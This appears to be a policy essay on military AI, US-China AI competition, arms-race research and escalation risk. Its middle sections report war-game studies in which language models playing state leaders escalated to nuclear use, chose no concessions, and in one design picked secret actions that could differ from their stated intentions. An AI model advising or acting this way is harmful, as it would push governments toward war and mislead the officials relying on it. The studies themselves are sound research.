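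Contractors are also involved in the planning. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a blog post summarizing reporting by The Intercept, states that Hegseth chose Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey to help lead a 120-day study of future warfare. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells decision-making software. China's military leaders have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which would give China a reason to want such software even if the United States had none.

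The American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. This one would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a service, and would spread drones and robots across the armed forces. Hegseth promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*).

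That sounds like an arms race, but the official mission statement mentions no rival. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, in which the project's leaders describe the mission as building cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. They want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and plan to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs legislation, but they wrote that if Congress does not provide it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The services will keep some role, since each will set up its own component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

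In a security dilemma, states respond to what a rival can do. A Chinese planner may therefore not care whether the United States created a new headquarters for robotic warfare out of fear of China or because of a quarrel over drone budgets. So a build-up with domestic causes can still start a race if the other side responds to it. The causes matter more for ending a race, because an agreement with China could remove only the part of the American build-up that is a response to China.

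### Keeping pace with a faster opponent

Scharre's account of how military AI could cause crisis escalation is the best known, and it starts with speed. Suppose that an officer on a warship needs 60 seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile, and a rival deploys missiles that arrive 40 seconds after the ship detects them. The ship's navy can accept the risk of losing the ship, or it can let software fire without approval. If it chooses the software, the ship may shoot at the rival's pilots before any person has looked at them. The rival may automate its own responses to protect them. Each decision is reasonable, but once both sides have automated, nobody is in a position to correct a mistake.

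Militaries already let machines fire on their own in a few roles, chiefly to defend ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles. These systems cover a small area and respond to incoming attacks. Scharre worries about extending them to wider operations, where an error could start a battle rather than just waste an interceptor. He rejects the label "arms race" for military AI in general, but accepts that a contest in speed would resemble a biological arms race, in which predator and prey both get faster and neither gains an advantage.

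He compares this with the stock market, where firms automated trading because slower firms lose money to faster ones. Prices could then collapse and rebound before people understood what was happening, as they did in the American "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. High-frequency trading was one contributor to such crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. No one can impose a circuit breaker on two rival states, so they would have to agree on one.

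The comparison between military AI and trading programs is useful, but trading programs deal with each other all day, while the weapons of rival powers seldom meet in peacetime. The danger is therefore concentrated in crises and in places where forces operate close together, such as contested waters. The comparison also understates how hard the damage would be to reverse, because exchanges canceled many of the most extreme trades after the flash crash, which is not possible with missile strikes.

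Escalation also depends on how much autonomy exists. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission on its own, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and urges the United States to start experimenting so that it can keep up. Only the first statement fits the rest of the paper's evidence, and the second is a small example of how a rival's lead can be exaggerated.

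### Less time for leaders

Faster weapons do not automatically leave presidents with less time, because AI affects three kinds of delay differently. The first is the time staff officers need to analyze information and prepare options. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* claims that AI cuts this from days to minutes, and gives competition with China as a reason to reorganize the staff around AI. The second is the time an officer has to approve a strike, which an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts at seconds. The third is the time political leaders have to decide whether to fight, wait or negotiate.

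If AI cuts staff work from days to minutes, leaders could use the time saved to think, which would make crises safer, but only if the other side waits too. If both militaries use the time to act sooner, leaders have to decide earlier, with less chance to hear from diplomats or learn that the first report was wrong. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo points toward acting sooner, since Hegseth wants to measure "cycle time" and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

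Scharre worries that military forces could operate faster than their political leaders can decide. This would make wars easier to start and harder to stop. A ceasefire requires a government to halt its side's attacks promptly, and if automated units have already retaliated for the enemy's last strike, each side may conclude that the other has broken the agreement.

### Fielding before testing is complete

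Competition can also speed up the fielding of weapons. Machine learning makes this riskier because a system that performs well in tests may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and its failures are hard to predict from its design. A 2019 RAND Corporation study found the Pentagon's testing procedures "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and would perform as intended.

Scharre's main example, which does not involve AI, is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Four of them crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of this condition. In April 2000 it caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager later said that meeting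 a funding deadline had mattered more than "making sure we'd done all the testing we could".

The V-22 program shows that a military will cut testing under pressure, and Scharre infers that fear of a rival could have the same effect. The inference is plausible, but the pressure on the V-22 program came from a budget, and an agreement with a foreign rival would not have relieved it. Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models is similar, because it is tied to when American companies release their models and would apply even if no Chinese model came out that month.

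An AI accident would escalate a crisis only if it harmed or seriously alarmed another country at a time of tension, and that country's leaders disbelieved the explanation or felt unable to wait for one. The V-22 crashes, by contrast, killed Americans and threatened no one else. Escalation by accident is therefore much less likely than an accident, but the risk grows as two rivals field more systems near each other before testing them properly.

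### AI near nuclear weapons

No government is known to let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Wondrasek notes that successive US administrations have insisted on keeping humans in charge of that decision. The more realistic worry is that militaries may use AI to help interpret the satellite and radar data that warn of an attack. A president with only minutes to respond would still make the decision, but may have to base it on an assessment that nobody has time to check.

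AI could also make a government doubt that its nuclear forces will work. According to a New York Times report, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), American agencies have used AI to check whether hostile AI could crack their nuclear codes. They were also testing whether Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could break into highly protected foreign networks. Suppose a country finds an AI intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis. It cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its missiles. If it fears losing the missiles, it has a reason to use them early, or to let lower-ranking officers launch them if they lose contact with the capital.

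This kind of escalation can happen without autonomous weapons or abnormal growth in spending. The same tools can also reduce the risk, because defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses first. The public texts of the two American memos of 2026 do not mention nuclear weapons, so they do not help in judging which effect is stronger. Each memo also provides for a classified annex.

### What holds the strategies back

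Soldiers do not want equipment that fails or attacks the wrong target, so military culture is in some ways a safeguard. Armed forces often demand sturdier equipment than civilian buyers do, even if it is heavier or harder to use. But they also accept accidents as part of the job. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all military deaths in that period. A commander may reject a system that fails every week but accept one that fails once a year, even though that one failure could cause a disaster if it came during a crisis.

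Slow procurement provides less protection than it seems to, because a bureaucracy can be slow overall and still rush the stage where caution matters most. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's chief buyer called "acquisition malpractice". Hegseth is also trying to remove the delays. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes his guidance, which is meant to shorten the approvals needed to buy and field weapons against drones.

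Legal review is a firmer obstacle, at least for weapons that clearly fall under the rules. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to examine autonomous weapons for human judgment, testing and the ability to shut them down. CSIS argues that officials still think of these weapons as drones and munitions and overlook the software that chooses targets for them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Because systems are updated frequently, soldiers may use a different version from the one lawyers approved a month earlier.

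Congress could make some of these safeguards harder to remove by writing them into law, because Hegseth's board cannot waive a statute. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but that is only an early step toward a law.

Private suppliers can impose their own limits because the Pentagon depends on models it did not build. In his January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responded by banning the company's products.

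The ban proved difficult to carry out, and officials' fear of falling behind a rival helped protect Anthropic, the supplier that was asking for limits. In mid-July, the New York Times reports, the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by September 1. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, kept using Mythos. Its senior officials argued that finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

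That protection may not last. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on, and to buy from several suppliers. He also ordered them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against these policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues read this as applying to companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). A supplier has leverage only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives, and the Pentagon can switch quickly. An official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use four days after its commercial release.

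## What evidence is there that arms races or military AI make war more likely?

Enough arms races have occurred since the early 19th century for political scientists to count how often war followed. Military AI is too new for such a count, so the evidence on it comes from war games, experiments in which language models play the leaders of states, and the few wars in which armies have used it.

### Counting the wars

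Wallace used his index of joint growth in military spending to identify which of 99 serious disputes between major powers followed an arms race. Of the 28 that did, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might play a central part in causing it.

Critics doubted both Wallace's index and his choice of cases. He never published the index, and others could not reproduce it. Most of the support for his finding came from the two world wars, which he split into pairs of countries, so one war could count many times. He included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when a world war was already under way. In 1983, Diehl tried to replicate the result using major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He found only 13 that followed an arms race, and three of those became wars. If arms races made no difference, he should have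 found about two wars, so there was roughly one more than expected. With so few arms races, his result can neither establish a link nor rule one out.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) largely settled this part of the argument. She combined the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes and found a positive link in every combination. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, using Diehl's own measure, 31 of 257 disputes became wars. If arms races were irrelevant, about 6 of those wars should have followed one, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand.

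| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three looked only at disputes, which is a problem if arms races prevent disputes from starting. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are in arms races and 100 are not. Fear of the other side's weapons keeps most of the racing pairs out of serious disputes, so only 10 have one, and 3 of those disputes become wars. Among the other pairs, 50 have serious disputes, and 5 of those become wars. Someone who studied only the disputes would conclude that arms races triple the risk of war, from 10 percent to 30, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

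Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* by first identifying arms races between pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars. This is the best statistical evidence against the maxim that a state that wants peace should prepare for war. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, with a provisional measure of mutual build-ups, show a gap close to the one Sample found. About 21 percent of the confrontations that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

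### Did the arming cause the fighting?

Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so arms races would come before wars even if they did nothing to cause them. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998, after a mutual build-up that arguably began in 1996. The build-up may have made each government more suspicious of the other, or both may have been arming because they already expected to fight. The case would look the same in a table of arms races and wars under either explanation.

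Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be indirect if arming brought hard-liners to power and they then chose war, and spurious if a quarrel over territory caused both the arming and the war. Gibler and his colleagues tried to address this by modeling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation, and still found an association between arms races and war. However, no dataset records what leaders privately expected, so a statistical model can't adjust for it.

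The First World War, the standard example, has the same ambiguity. On the usual account, Germany gave Austria-Hungary its "blank check" in July 1914 and attacked France in August because its leaders feared falling behind in the arms race. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues instead that the great powers' strategies drove the arms race. If so, an agreement to buy fewer weapons would have left those strategies, the main danger, in place.

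Nioutsikos argues in the journal *All Azimuth* that the debate has reached a stalemate. Researchers have inferred motive from rivalry, assuming that rivals who arm at the same time must be arming against each other. He proposes first finding the periods of mutual build-up, then looking for evidence of motive in each. This is slow work, but no other method could show whether a state armed because it feared a rival's weapons or because it planned to attack.

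These statistics are limited evidence about AI, because they concern total military spending and the present build-up does not clearly meet Wallace's definition. Huntington thought that qualitative races were less likely to end in war than quantitative ones, because each new technology gives the side that is behind another chance to catch up. He also thought that war was most likely early in a race, before the two sides had settled into a pattern. Competition in military AI is mostly qualitative and still at an early stage, so his first claim suggests a lower risk of war and his second a higher one.

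Nuclear weapons are another reason not to treat Sample's 26 percent as the chance that a dispute over Taiwan becomes a war. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades and had many disputes without going to war.

### War games with human players

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, ran a war game about an imagined future crisis in East Asia. Both sides had AI and autonomous systems throughout their forces, and the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also made their systems more or less autonomous to show resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. The RAND team concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines may be worse than people at recognizing when an opponent is trying to calm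 things down.

This was a single game about machines that did not exist, so its designers had to decide in advance how the machines would behave. If designers assume that autonomous systems react faster than their commanders, some unintended escalation is almost certain. The game can show how people responded to such machines, so their use of autonomy settings as a signal is the more interesting result.

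Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give some support to the idea that this signal would work. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. A government could therefore have a reason to automate other than speed. Such a threat could prevent a war, but if it fails, the loss of control makes the war harder to stop.

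Computers may also change how people play war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Emery (2021), who found that heavily computerized war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. His explanation was that computer models leave out the non-material costs of war, and that players in a realistic setting feel the weight of their decisions. This hypothesis concerns older software, but it applies just as well to a staff officer reading options off a screen.

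### Language models in charge of imaginary states

Researchers can run far more war games with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than with people, and they can read the explanations the models generate. Later researchers usually start from an experiment by Rivera and his colleagues.

In each simulation, a single model controlled eight nations, loosely based on real ones, that dealt with each other over 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences.

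The five models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to avoid harm. All five escalated to some degree, most of them even from the peaceful start, and it was hard to predict when. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes the study, pointing out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and cites similar results by Xu and colleagues (2025) for 12 newer models.

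Unlike Rivera's team, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared the models with human players, using a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive than the national security experts. But the models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers told them to act out a discussion among the players or simply state what a team would do. In the acted-out discussions, the imaginary players hardly engaged with each other.

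Kenneth Payne's 2026 study received the most press coverage. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

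GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75 percent with one. This fits the worry that leaders with less time will act sooner. However, Payne warns that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

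Some of the escalation came from the game's rules. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. Three times a model's action ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the game replaced it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The prompts also encouraged escalation. They told one rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and a model that lost had no future in which it could benefit from having avoided nuclear war.

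The 95 percent figure also depends on counting games rather than decisions. An average game had about 15 turns, and so about 30 decisions. If each decision independently had a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one strike. With a 2 percent chance, 45 percent of games would.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each resulting question to eight American and Chinese models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but chose threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. The two most escalatory models, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, but so is the least escalatory, ERNIE. The results therefore do not show that one country's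 models are more escalatory than the other's.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer on all five attempts at a crisis question only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, which may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. Wording had a smaller effect in this study, at most 8 percentage points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasized coercion.

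Multiple-choice questions can make models seem less cooperative than they are. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control agreements about 70 percent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the arms control questions and let the models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

### From a model's answer to a government's decision

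*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that these experiments provide data on language models, not on the people who would fight a war. It plausibly attributes the models' escalation to their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record learns the exaggeration.

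That explanation makes the experiments worse evidence about leaders but more relevant to anyone who plans to take a model's advice. Such advice could cause a war only if a government used a model in a crisis, the model recommended escalation with the instructions and documents it had been given, and officials accepted the recommendation when they would otherwise have held back. The experiments provide evidence only about the second condition, and that evidence is imperfect because a military system may behave differently from the models the researchers tested.

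Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rules out letting a model make the decision, but a model could still draft the list of options, and Rivera's team worried that officials would come to approve such recommendations with little thought. The evidence lacks an experiment in which officials handle the same crisis with and without a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models among the research still to be done.

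### What armies have done with AI in war

In Ukraine, autonomy has mostly taken over the last part of a drone's flight. A pilot picks a target on a video screen, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A person still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone.

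This is good evidence that autonomy makes weapons more effective, and that an army facing jamming will give up some control to get it. But it doesn't help much in judging whether AI starts wars, because Russia invaded before either side had many such drones. Russia's political leaders deliberately chose to invade and, seven months later, to mobilize reservists.

The war in Gaza provides evidence on how AI affects the pace of targeting. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said checking a name often took about 20 seconds, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking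 intelligence. If the officers were right, human approval had become close to a formality. The software would then have made the war deadlier by supplying more targets, which is a kind of escalation, but commanders would have chosen to accept so little checking.

An older case comes closest to the accident people fear in a crisis. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for incoming threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. The victims were on the same side as the crews who fired, so the mistakes did not widen the war. If a rival had lost two aircraft this way during a standoff, it would have had only the Americans' word that it was an accident.

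## Are the United States and China running the same race, and can either win it?

Most talk of winning the AI race is about the models rather than the weapons armies build with them. One country could win such a race only if both wanted roughly the same thing and the first to get it could keep it.

### What each country is trying to do

American policy, as set out in the White House's 2025 action plan, centers on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the belief behind this policy, that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century. Investors have made a similar bet. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, put the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion.

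Chinese developers have put more of their effort into efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to constraints on the industry and to the government's priorities, and describes the developers as racing "along other axes of progress". According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence say that American laboratories use their plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms may give up some performance for lower costs.

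Chinese policy documents, including the State Council's 2017 plan, also emphasize the use of AI. In August 2025 the council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" program, with targets of 70 percent adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar products by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's best evidence that China is not sprinting toward AGI is that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 AI chip after the US government allowed its sale in China. The H200 was better than any domestic chip the laboratories could get, but the Chinese government wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country that put AI capability above everything else would not refuse the better chip, or make developers pass a security assessment before they release any AI service to the public, as China does.

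However, some Chinese laboratories also want the most advanced AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, have both named AGI as their companies' goal. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A company that cared only about low costs would have little reason to build such a large model.

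The Chinese government is also interested in frontier AI. China's main intelligence agency has made getting around American controls on AI technology a national priority, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 is still consistent with this if China wants advanced AI but would rather wait for it than depend on an American supplier.

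The difference in goals therefore depends on how much of China's emphasis on efficiency is a choice. If Chinese developers economize because they are short of chips, they will behave more like American laboratories once they have more, and Kimi K3 suggests that at least one of them would. The Chinese government chose its adoption targets and would probably keep them even if developers had more chips. The two countries' laboratories are therefore in much the same race, but their governments differ more in what they would count as success.

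### Why a lead may not last

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that neither country can win. The race to the moon ended when astronauts landed there, but AI has no such endpoint, because developers can always follow one model with a better one. A country could make its lead permanent only by using it to disable the other, by conquest, by destroying the other's ability to do AI research, or by threatening annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say that anyone who means this by "winning" is proposing a war of domination and should admit it.

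Their other main argument is that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Researchers sometimes publish it, as Google did in 2017 with the design of the transformer, on which today's language models are based. OpenAI used that design to overtake Google. Companies also release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama. Meta then reportedly assembled teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

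Secrecy does not stop a rival from copying a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, and many move to other countries. The research group MacroPolo, which Graylin and Rosenwasser cite, found that over two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers had trained in other countries.

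Finally, a country can use spies to steal AI technology it cannot replicate. AI companies keep their models in networked data centers, which are easier to steal from than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets. Arbel and Tokson know of at least one theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and suspect that others went unnoticed.

Their main example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that models would become more capable if they did more computation while answering, but nobody had shown this on a large scale until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew what mattered most to them, that the approach worked, and could commit people and chips to it. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

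OpenAI could hardly have avoided this leak, since selling o1 revealed that such a model was possible. Arbel and Tokson add that the American lead had rested largely on chips, data and money. After o1, a better algorithm mattered as much as a bigger data center, which gave Chinese laboratories a chance to innovate rather than follow.

This example is probably close to the best case for their argument. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. By that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. R1's four months would therefore match the shortest lag on record. DeepSeek was also catching up with a model that OpenAI would soon surpass with o3, released in April 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American by Epoch's measure, so knowledge has spread fast enough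 to keep China close but not to put it ahead.

### What is harder to copy

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, have lasted for decades. Chipmakers use EUV lithography to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, and less than 1 percent of the light's energy reaches the chip. The first machines cost more than $100 million, and even Intel doubted the technology was viable. A rival who read every paper on EUV would still lack the factories, the capital and the skills that engineers learn only by practice.

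Arbel and Tokson reply that AI advances spread through papers, hiring and access to the models. This is true of models but much less so of the AI stack as a whole. Models are among the easiest technologies to copy, but developers train frontier models on chips made with EUV machines, which are among the hardest.

This gives the United States a large advantage in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, most of them less powerful. But it also argued that national totals matter less than whether one laboratory can get enough chips to train one very large model. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, so China's projected total was enough for 46 such runs. It would be enough for two runs if each required 2 million chips, and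 for none if each required 5 million.

CSIS therefore expects China to keep up for now by concentrating its chips in a few places, but to struggle around 2030, when a single model may need millions of chips. That forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow. CSIS also expects China to look for algorithms that need less compute, and if it finds them, the American advantage will matter less.

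### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead could also last if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The country with the better AI would then make faster progress and pull further ahead.

Whether this would produce a winner depends on how fast the returns grow. Suppose that the leader's AI doubles in capability during the first year, and that the follower always reaches the same level seven months after the leader. The leader's capability after *t* months could follow any of three paths:

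- steady gains, with capability at 1 + *t*/12
- exponential growth, at 2^(*t*/12), so that every doubling takes a year
- accelerating growth, at 24/(24 − *t*), so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before

The table shows how many times more capable the leader's AI would be than the follower's.

| Months from the start | Steady gains | Exponential growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
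| 12 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 23 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

The follower is seven months behind throughout, but how much that lag matters depends on the type of growth. With steady gains, it gradually matters less. Exponential growth, which Arbel and Tokson treat as the condition for a durable advantage, widens the absolute gap in this example but only keeps the ratio constant. The leader pulls away decisively only if growth is faster than exponential. Such growth cannot continue for long, since the formula reaches infinity at 24 months, so the outcome depends on how far the process gets before something stops it.

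People who expect a winner must therefore assume that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and that shortages of chips or electricity don't end the process early. They must also assume the follower cannot steal or imitate the crucial steps, and that the leader would use its brief advantage to do something the follower could not later undo. Those who expect no winner need to reject only one of these assumptions, but they have to be confident that whatever limits the leader will do so before it is far enough ahead to act.

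Arbel and Tokson think it will. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and they expect the final bottlenecks to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. China is adding power plants much faster than the United States is.

The available data do not settle the matter. Since o1 appeared, the frontier has risen in a straight line on Epoch AI's index, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of capability, so a straight line could hide exponential growth in what the models can do. The data also mostly cover a period when people still did the research. If AI did it, the number of AI researchers a country could run would depend on its chips, and the follower's lag might grow beyond the current seven months.

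### How large is the lead now?

Every recent measure puts American models ahead, but the size of the lead varies. Epoch measures how far Chinese models lag in time, while others compare test scores. One of these is Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global summarizes in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence publishes another estimate, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reports a more recent figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

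Two other comparisons concern Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example by turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the scores.

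| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 60 to 57 |
| Cyberattack tests, Kimi K3 and average of top US models | July 2026 | 76.2% to 32.2% |

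The percentages come from different tests, so the table does not show that the gap grew between April and June. Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the broad index, at about a fifth of the cost, but scored less than half as well as the top American models at cyberattacks. The cyberattack result may matter more to a government worried about military power.

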